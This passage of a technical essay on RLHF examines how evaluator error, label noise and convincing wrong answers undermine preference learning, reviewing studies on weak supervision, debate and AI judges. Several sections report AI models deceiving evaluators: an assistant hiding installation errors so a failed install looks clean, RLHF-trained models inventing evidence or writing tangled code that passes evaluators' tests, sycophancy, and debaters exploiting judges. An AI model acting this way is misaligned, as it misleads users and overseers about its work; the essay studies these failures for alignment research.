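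Don-Yehiya and colleagues also considered having people judge their pairs of answers, but a small trial showed this was too difficult. The answers were so long that people lost track of small details, and the topics required expertise in too many fields. A better test would use short tasks with known answers. Each person would attempt a task and then choose between two responses to it, and the researchers would compare how accurately that person chose on tasks they had solved and on tasks they had failed.

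## What evaluator error does to the guarantee

In Theorem 1, Zhan and colleagues measure every policy by the reward function behind the evaluators' choices. If evaluators overrate some responses, a policy can meet the theorem's guarantee by giving responses that only seem good.

### What the theorem leaves out

Let r_h be the evaluator's reward, and let r* now mean the true reward. (Zhan and colleagues need only one symbol, because they treat the two as the same.) J_h and J* are a policy's average rewards under each. Then

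J*(target) − J*(learned) = [J_h(target) − J_h(learned)] + E_target[r* − r_h] + E_learned[r_h − r*].

E_target is an average over the target policy's responses, and E_learned is an average over the learned policy's. The equation follows from converting each policy's value from one reward to the other.

The bracketed term is how far the learned policy falls short of the target by the evaluator's standards. Theorem 1 bounds this quantity, and more comparisons shrink it. E_target[r* − r_h] is how much the evaluator undervalues the target, and E_learned[r_h − r*] is how much the evaluator overvalues the learned policy. More comparisons do not shrink either of these, because they improve the estimate of r_h but contain no information about how r_h differs from r*.

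Evaluator errors do harm only when they favour some responses over others. If an evaluator scores every response one point too high, the errors cancel out when responses are compared.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what a system did. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator. If that policy is worse than the truly best one, the whole loss must come from misjudgement, because no policy looks better to the evaluator than the learned one. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator must then overestimate the learned policy more than the best one (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

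In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant installs software and the user reads only the log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves a clean log, which a trusting user may rate above an honest report of failure. Overjustification happens when the user is too suspicious. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so the assistant turns on long, detailed logs to prove that it did the work, even though the user dislikes them.

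### Random slips

An evaluator who knows which response is better may still click on the wrong one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses labels that flip at random with the same probability ε for every pair. If the evaluator's real preference for a response has probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.4, a 73 per cent preference becomes a 55 per cent one. The margin over 50 per cent shrinks to a fifth of its size, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

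At a flip rate of ε, the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 100 at 0.45. Enough data makes up for the errors if the rate is below 0.5, but at 0.5 the labels contain no information.

This result assumes that the learner knows ε and corrects for it, though Chowdhury and colleagues say that in practice they would tune it on the data. If the learner ignores evaluator errors, evaluators still choose the better response in each pair more often, but the learner underestimates large reward gaps more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, it estimates a gap of 1 as 0.57 and a gap of 3 as 1.2.

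In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat slips as lapses of attention. Their annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random, which reverses the careful choice half the time. The flip rate ε is therefore (1 − η)/2, so an annotator with ε = 0.4 judges only one pair in five carefully.

To catch such people, Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. A careful annotator with stable preferences gives the same answer both times, while one who is careful 80 per cent of the time gives the same answer on 90 per cent of the repeats. But an annotator who makes the same mistake every time also passes this test. An expert could catch that mistake by checking the labels, unless the expert makes it too. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four datasets the expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per annotator.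 Many of those pairs are so close that people can reasonably disagree, so a single disagreement with the expert is weak evidence against the annotator.

The formula for random slips also fails if the slips depend on the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers systematic shifts in the rater's state, and notes that the available datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and choices. If tired evaluators favoured short answers, for example, this would look the same in the data as a real preference for brevity.

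### Responses that look equally good

In the running example, responses A to D have true rewards of 1 to 4. Suppose evaluators score D at 3, the same as C. They then value "always C" and "always D" equally, so a learner that always gives C meets the guarantee for a target that always gives D. The bracket is zero, but the evaluators undervalue the target by 1, so the true loss is 1 however many comparisons they make.

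Pessimism tends to break the tie in favour of C, which the model gives far more often than D. Best-of-50 also loses much of its advantage. It averages 3.64 with a perfect scorer. A scorer that cannot tell C from D chooses between them at random, so best-of-50 returns D about 10 per cent of the time and its average falls to 3.1.

If the evaluators could see a slight difference and scored D at 3.1, they would prefer it to C 52.5 per cent of the time. The learner could then find D eventually, but it would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as for a gap of 1. A weak ability to judge therefore increases the amount of data needed, as random slips do, but the gain is lost if evaluators can't see any difference.

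Lang and colleagues describe a case in which the user cannot tell at all whether the assistant arranged to hide errors, because the log of a successful installation looks the same either way. The user's choices can therefore reveal only an average of the rewards for hiding and not hiding errors, weighted by how likely the user thinks each case is. A reward function could assign an arbitrarily high reward to hiding errors and still fit every choice, provided it assigned a correspondingly lower reward to the honest version. Even a learner that knew exactly how the user interprets logs could not rule that function out.

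### A convincing wrong answer

Now suppose evaluators score A to D correctly, but the model also produces F, a convincing but wrong response. Its true reward is 0, and the evaluators score it at 5. F makes up 2 per cent of the model's responses, and C's share falls from 18 to 16 per cent.

F is as common as D, so the data covers "always F" exactly as well as "always D", with a density ratio of 50. In 1,000 comparisons of the model's responses, about 39 compare F with something else, and evaluators choose F in about 37 of them. Pessimism does not exclude F, because it protects against uncertainty about what evaluators prefer, and these comparisons show clearly that they prefer F.

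With enough comparisons, the learned policy always gives F. If the target is "always D", the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1, so the evaluators rate the learned policy above the target. They do not undervalue D, but they overvalue F by 5, so the true loss is 4. Theorem 1 still holds, but its guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the average response in the data applies only to the evaluators' reward. In true reward, training lowers the model's average from 1.66 to 0, below the worst response any demonstrator would write.

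More comparisons let the learner support larger density ratios. Each row of the table gives the policy that evaluators would value most within one limit on the ratio.

| Largest density ratio | True reward if the model never gives F | Evaluators' reward with F | True reward with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 2.60 |
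| 25 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With F in the data, true reward rises at first because the learner is mostly moving from A and B to C. True reward then falls while the evaluators' reward keeps rising. More comparisons would make the final result worse.

The evaluators misjudge 2 per cent of the model's own responses by 5 points, so their average error on those responses is only 0.1. They would probably look like excellent judges in a spot check. But a policy with a density ratio of 50 can multiply that average error by 50, just as it can make a rare good response 50 times as likely.

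Wider sampling can therefore make the result worse. If the model never gave F, and the reward class allowed any score for it, a pessimistic learner with enough data would choose D and earn 4. Once F appears in 2 per cent of responses, the same learner earns 0. Sampling repeatedly from the improved model also makes F more common. Under the update rule used earlier for repeated sampling, true reward rises from 1.66 to 1.83 after one round but falls to 0.25 after three, when F makes up 93 per cent of responses.

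Additional evaluators help only if enough of them recognise that F is worth 0. If 70 per cent are fooled and the rest are not, F still beats D in about 52 per cent of comparisons. If 60 per cent are fooled, F wins fewer than half.

### When training makes a flaw more common

Agreement with a user's mistake is a realistic version of F. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes such agreement more common. As before, let R be the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution, agreement becomes more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(R/β) is higher among responses that agree than among those that correct the user.

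With light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards, but heavy training gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 1, while 95 per cent of those that agree score 0 and the other 5 per cent are so charming that they score 5. Agreeing responses average only 0.25, and training with β = 2 makes them slightly rarer. With heavier training, at β = 1, the average of e^(R/β) is 8.4 for agreement and 2.7 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that RLHF was reducing the problem.

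Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where a larger N gives more weight to the highest-scoring samples. In the example with F, the average true reward falls from 2.51 with best-of-8 to 1.02 with best-of-64. In their experiments across several models and datasets, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way behaviour would shift.

### How much bad labels cost, and when developers can correct them

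Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, put random and systematic errors into a single guarantee. Each label may flip at random, and with probability α it comes instead from an arbitrary source, which could always favour the worse response. Leaving out constants, their bound on the loss is

coverage coefficient × (c × √(log(K/δ)/n) + α).

Here c is 1/(1 − 2ε) for flip rate ε, K is the number of policies the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Random flips multiply the term that shrinks as n grows, while α stays the same. The coverage coefficient also multiplies α, so the guarantee permits a larger error from the same share of bad labels when coverage is poor.

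*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier bound with √α in place of α. If 1 per cent of labels are bad, the newer analysis reduces this factor from 0.1 to 0.01. But lower bounds for the underlying estimation problem show that no algorithm can remove the α altogether.

The order of the errors also matters. If evaluators misjudge a pair and then sometimes click the wrong button, the slips weaken the effect of the misjudgements, and correcting for the slips only restores that effect to its original size. If bad labels enter after the slips, for example because somebody tampers with the file, the correction magnifies their effect. The last term is then c × α, which is five times α at a flip rate of 0.4.

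Developers can sometimes correct a systematic error if they know what it is. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Lang and colleagues simulated a learner that knew what evaluators could see and what they would infer from it. In three of four cases, the learner found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the evaluators' choices did not contain enough information to identify the right reward.

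Both corrections need an accurate description of the error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to learn this description from the data by letting the chance of a flipped label vary from pair to pair. Its guarantee of finding the right flip probabilities assumes a reward model or policy that already predicts the true preferences, which is what the developers were hoping to obtain for a response like F.

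### Can evaluators be wrong?

All of this assumes that the true reward, r*, differs from the evaluators' reward, r_h. Someone might object that RLHF is supposed to give people what they prefer, so r_h is r* by definition. F would then be the best response, because people like it best.

Whether this is right depends on why a developer is asking people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators:

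- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** annotators are entitled to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement can clearly be wrong, since the designers may disagree with them. Coyne puts InstructGPT's annotators in this group. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with them. The true reward here is whatever the researchers would have chosen on reflection.

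Annotators who provide evidence can also be wrong. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. If F is a confident answer with the wrong dose, everyone preferring it does not make the dose safe. Most evaluators would presumably change their minds if they learned the dose was wrong, so F doesn't serve their own preferences very well either.

The objection is strongest when annotators have authority. If a representative group decides how a chatbot should handle a political controversy, there may be no separate standard for calling its decision mistaken. Undervaluation and overvaluation then disappear from the decomposition, apart from slips and misunderstandings, and Theorem 1 bounds the whole loss. But Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by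 their decisions. A few dozen contractors chosen for agreeing with a company's researchers do not meet these conditions.

One response can raise several of these questions. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" includes correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and recommends collecting a separate judgement for each. In a medical answer, for example, designers could reasonably choose the tone, but the dose is a matter of fact. A single label for which answer is better combines the two, so a pleasant tone can outweigh a wrong dose.

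Coyne generally prefers the evidence model for factual questions because designers have no special knowledge of them. This is a good reason for designers not to overrule annotators, but it also means that probably nobody at the company will notice if the annotators are wrong about the dose.

Preferences can also fail to define a goal, because no reward function r_h perfectly fits the circular preferences described earlier. Zhou and colleagues handle these cycles by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a simple cycle of three responses, that policy gives each response a third of the time. This method doesn't correct evaluators' mistakes, so if they mistakenly prefer F to everything else, the policy it finds is still "always F".

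### Generalising from pairs that people judge well

A more promising reply is that people judge many pairs reliably, and a reward model might learn from those judgments what makes a response good. It could then score difficult responses correctly even though no person can.

Part of this works without any special assumption about how reward models generalise. Suppose developers keep only the comparisons that people judge well, so that the labels follow the true reward. If the reward class contains r*, Theorem 1 then applies to r* itself, and the decomposition no longer includes evaluator error. Coverage changes, because the coefficient C now depends only on the remaining pairs. In the example, removing every comparison that involves F leaves "always F" uncovered. A pessimistic learner avoids it and, with enough data, chooses D.

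Discarding unreliable comparisons thus replaces errors in judgement with gaps in coverage, which pessimism can handle. But this requires knowing which comparisons are unreliable. Like the filters described earlier, it also removes excellent responses that nobody can judge.

To score such responses, the reward model has to extend what it learned from easier pairs. In the linear version of the theory, reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are correctness and polish, and the correct answer is also the more polished one in every easy pair. The labels are all accurate, but we can't tell from them which feature people are rewarding. C is then infinite for a target that gives plain, correct answers when the reference answers are polished and wrong. If one easy pair in 100 instead compares a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one, and the features differ by one unit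 each, C falls to 10. If half the pairs do so, C is about 1.4. Qualities that don't go together in the hard pairs must therefore also vary separately in the easy ones, and the same weights must apply to both sets of pairs.

A deeper difficulty with the correctness feature is that reliable labels can't distinguish being correct from looking correct to a careful person. The two coincide on pairs that people judge well, so the true reward r* and the evaluators' reward r_h make the same predictions there. A learner therefore can't determine from any number of these labels which reward to use on other pairs. If the reward class contains both, C is infinite for any target that has a smaller lead over the reference under r_h than under r*.

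A pessimistic learner that treated both r* and r_h as plausible would avoid F, because r* gives it a low score. But if r_h scored C and D alike, the learner would have no firm reason to choose D over C, because D scores higher only under r*. Pessimism would therefore protect the learner from the evaluators' worst mistakes but would not let it improve much on their judgement.

Ordinary reward modelling usually produces a single reward function. Whether that function tracks correctness or the appearance of correctness on hard questions depends on the network, its pretraining and the training method. The reply assumes that these favour correctness. They might, since a model that has already learned a lot about medicine may find "the dose is right" an easier rule to learn than "a careful layperson would think the dose is right". But the theorem doesn't support this hope about how networks learn.

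*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and language models used as judges respond to surface features such as structure, length, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5 per cent of the time, and across all the features their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. The researchers traced the problem to training data in which these features were unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected responses.

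The researchers picked these features because they suspected a bias, so the models may do better on other qualities. But the models were compared with human preferences, and people can generally see whether an answer is vague or padded with jargon. If reward models misjudge even these qualities, developers need separate evidence before trusting them on qualities that people can't see.

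## Experiments with unreliable, informed and assisted evaluators

The loss from response F in the running example is based on invented numbers. Such losses are difficult to measure in real training, because when a task is too hard for people to judge, researchers usually can't tell how well the trained model did either. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with known answers and deliberately make the supervision poor.

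### Poor demonstrations, poor comparisons

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) varied the quality of demonstrations separately from the quality of comparisons, so their results are direct evidence on whether training depends more on how well people write or on how well they judge.

Small language models took the place of human demonstrators and evaluators. The demonstrator learned from the correct answers to half of the training questions, then generated demonstrations for the other half, often with mistakes. The evaluator, a second model of the same kind, learned to pick correct answers over weaker attempts that the demonstrator had generated partway through its training. A larger model then learned from the demonstrations and the evaluator's comparisons.

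| Task | Small model (supervisor) | Larger model (learner) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| School mathematics | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Writing database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following safe instructions and refusing unsafe ones | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

(The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

The larger model first imitated demonstrations written by the small model. In all four settings it became more accurate than the small model, but it also copied some of the small model's mistakes, so it was less accurate than when it learned from correct demonstrations.

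Preference training came next, in several rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each question, the larger model wrote six responses in three pairs, and the evaluator chose one from each pair. The demonstrations could affect these responses only through their effect on the model that wrote them.

In one mathematics setting, Ye and colleagues then replaced the small evaluator with an oracle that compares each response with the known answer and always selects the better one. DPO now improved the larger model, even though it had started from poor demonstrations. It also improved a model that had learned only from the correct demonstrations. The model's own samples already included better answers, presumably some to questions that the demonstrator had got wrong, and the oracle could identify them.

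With the small evaluator back in place, DPO produced little or no improvement in any of the four settings. Ye and colleagues report in their appendix that when Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B, accuracy was 35.9 per cent after one round and 34.1 per cent after four. More training on this evaluator's choices made the results worse, as it does in the running example once the learner has enough data to find F.

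Random errors don't seem to be the cause. Ye and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that Chowdhury and colleagues designed to correct for randomly flipped labels. Its accuracy after four rounds was 33.9 per cent, no better than ordinary DPO's. Two other variants meant for noisy labels finished at 34.6 and 35.3 per cent. The small evaluator probably makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, which a correction for random flips doesn't address.

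The evaluator's choices still contained some useful information. Accuracy after one round of DPO was 32 per cent when training used all of the choices, and 36 per cent when it used only the 15 per cent in which the evaluator was most confident. The results above all come from this second, more favourable version.

### A cautious penalty and a poor judge

DPO penalises the model for drifting from the version trained only to imitate demonstrations, and Ye and colleagues tried a wide range of penalties. With the oracle, a weak penalty worked best because it let the model move far towards better answers. With the small evaluator, a weak penalty let the model learn the evaluator's mistakes, and accuracy fell. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model close to its starting point, which included errors learned from the demonstrations. Only a narrow range of penalties in between produced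 any gain, and it was small.

The running example has the same dilemma. With F in the data, the best limit on the density ratio in the earlier table gives a true reward of 2.80, whereas the learner could reach 4 if evaluators were not fooled by F. The limit protects the learner from unreliable evaluators, but here it also prevents about half of the possible improvement.

Ye and colleagues propose a different use for the same comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. Instead of training the model on the evaluator's preferences, developers use them to correct the demonstrations:

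1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the evaluator to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
4. Where the evaluator prefers the new answer, replace the demonstration, starting with the most confident choices and stopping at 15 per cent of the dataset.
5. Train a fresh model on the corrected set, then repeat.

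The split matters because a model tends to reproduce the demonstrations it has trained on, mistakes included.

| Round | Accuracy with DPO | Accuracy with label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

These figures are for Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B on mathematics. Refinement also did better than DPO in the other three settings. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without consulting the evaluator, performance got worse on every task. So the evaluator's choices were good enough to improve the data, although DPO benefited little from them.

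A likely reason is that refinement copies the evaluator's mistakes without multiplying them. Suppose F makes up 2 per cent of the demonstrations and 2 per cent of the new answers. Even if the evaluator accepts F every time, one round can raise its share of the demonstrations to at most about 4 per cent. Under the update rule used earlier for repeated sampling, one round raises F from 2 to 27 per cent. But refinement also spreads a rare excellent response slowly, and it can't remove a flaw that the evaluator never notices.

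### People in a hurry

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with human supervisors. Online workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 everyday instructions, spending between one and two minutes on each. Workers had about 30 seconds, and at most a minute, to judge each pair of responses. They weren't allowed to look anything up for either task. Llama 3 70B was the learner, and both methods ran for two rounds.

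Label refinement again improved on the original demonstrations and beat DPO. But the results suggest that the hurried comparisons were fairly reliable, unlike the small evaluator's. Half a minute of judging apparently produced better supervision than a minute or two of writing, as one would expect if judging is easier.

Some of that reliability came from selecting comparisons. Both methods used only those in which the worker was at least moderately confident, and DPO kept only the most confident 30 per cent. People can also often see at a glance which response to an everyday instruction is better. The study therefore provides little evidence about how hurried people would judge a long proof.

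The simulated results cover only one preference method, DPO, and training with a separate reward model might work better or worse. The evaluator was also a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from a person's. It was trained to spot a small model's errors but then judged a larger model, whose errors it had not seen. Human evaluators face a similar change when models improve, but they can adapt to it.

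Still, the oracle result is hard to reconcile with the idea that demonstrators set the limit, because the demonstrations were equally poor with both evaluators and training worked only with the oracle.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

In the simulation by Ye and colleagues, DPO lowered accuracy by learning an evaluator's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such training also makes wrong answers harder for people to detect.

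The researchers used two tasks, and for each they compared a model trained only to imitate good responses with the same model after RLHF. In the reading task, Llama 2 7B received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to competition problems.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human judgements of arguments from that task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

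The hired evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and question answering, and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each response, and the students had ten. None of them knew whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
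|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

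After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues describe two incorrect solutions to the same problem. The one written before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but was easy to recognise as wrong. The one written after RLHF passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote.

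These programs look like real examples of response F, but a later review of the code found that the training had been very unusual.

### A judge that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) had planned to build on the experiment. While reproducing the reading results, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting model already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

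This happened because the training code gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. The reward model could reward an argument for sounding plausible, but could not check it against the text. The code also cut off the story given to the model in training after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, it answered no for 86 to 88 per cent of the examples.

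A model in that position can't learn to be right, and its reward doesn't depend on whether it is, so it can only become more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36 to 70 per cent. The lower start may reflect unfinished responses, which were common early in training.)

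To check whether the newer model caused the gain, they kept it but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance. With Llama 2, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. This did not happen with the newer model, so that part of the original result may depend on Llama 2. The model needs the story to find the right answer, and the judge needs it to reward that answer. This check removed the story from the judge and shortened it for the model at the same time, so it can't show how much each change mattered.

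The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the rise from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent and also lacked the story. They did not rerun the programming experiment either. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

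Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers after training still stands, but the training relied on a judge that could not know which answers were right. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and better evidence of what happens when a judge lacks the relevant facts. The information a judge has matters as much as its skill, since even a reward model with perfect reasoning would have failed just as badly without the story.

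A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most adults about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators in this study had three minutes. They were wrong about 40 per cent of the time even before RLHF, which is close to guessing. With more time, the same people might have judged much better. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

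### Reading a critique before judging

Another AI system could point out errors that evaluators miss. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested a form of this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 46.1 per cent of them correctly, and people working alone did worse. People were right 53.1 per cent of the time when they reviewed the model's answers, and 56.3 per cent when they reviewed its critiques of those answers.

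People could therefore improve on answers that were, on average, better than their own. The additional benefit of the critiques is uncertain, since the difference between 53.1 and 56.3 per cent is one question in 32. On an English test with a larger model, people were also faster at judging critiques, which took 15 minutes, than at answering the questions themselves, which took 22.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied critiques with AI judges instead of human ones. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 per cent.

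With the researchers' main instructions, adding the critic raised macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so developers could skip them.

In the three successful pairings, judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. A difference of that size can determine whether a response like F wins most of its comparisons.

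The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. There it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked solutions far less often after receiving a critique. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that a critic helps if it knows more than the judge and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify.

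Human judges could fail in the same way. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also reported problems that did not exist. An evaluator who accepts every objection would only replace missed flaws with false ones.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

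Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger human studies, with 507 participants, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

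Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it roughly where it was, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is modest. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 53 of 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Participants started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the result clearly shows that debate corrected some false beliefs, but not that people who had read a debate did better than chance.

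Combining judges helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent when participants talked the question over after reading the debate.

Confidence also predicted accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence rating of at least 85 out of 100. A developer who kept only these confident judgements would have more accurate labels but would discard nearly three-quarters of the data, probably including most of the difficult cases.

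*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller effect for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

Consultancy had little chance of doing well in the study by Carro and colleagues. The researchers assigned the adviser each statement to defend in turn, so it was wrong half the time, and a participant who always believed it would have been right only half the time. In practice, a developer would let the adviser argue for its own answer, which is usually right when the model is strong.

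*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people received several kinds of assistance in judging a capable model's answers. None produced an overall advantage. The researchers knew of no published test in which people aided by a special procedure had outperformed people who simply consulted a leading model that was free to give its own assessment.

As a judge of the same statements, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 84.8 per cent of the time before reading any debate. Participants who copied its answers would have been right far more often than those who read a debate and decided for themselves. But evaluators who copy a model add no information beyond its answers. If they copied the model they were meant to be judging, its mistakes would enter the training data.

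Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that change could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A persuasive case for the wrong answer can do more harm to a judge that starts out mostly right, because the judge has more correct answers to change.

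Nearly all of these experiments test judges on arguments from models that had not been trained against those judges. In RLHF, the judge's decisions become the reward, so a model can learn which arguments persuade the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate reduces such exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with human judges, which would be the most relevant to preference data.

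### Replacing people with AI judges

Developers could let an AI judge make the comparisons where it is better than the available people. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people themselves.

Weak AI judges can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Afzali and colleagues (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, weighted each comparison by how confident a weak model was in it. With 20 per cent of the human labels, their method produced a better model than standard DPO did with all of them. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found when they kept only their evaluator's most confident choices. The method makes preference data cheaper, but a judge that learns from human labels will tend to repeat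 the mistakes people make consistently.

AI judges do worst on the tasks where people most need help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

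Even the 77 per cent figure may overstate how well people judge research proposals, because it measures agreement with other experts. In the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, experts' scores poorly predicted how the projects turned out. A model that matched expert labels perfectly would repeat any errors the experts share.

### Tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can check responses against a known answer or a set of tests, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that a person then no longer has to inspect each response, but people still have influence through the answer or tests attached to each task.

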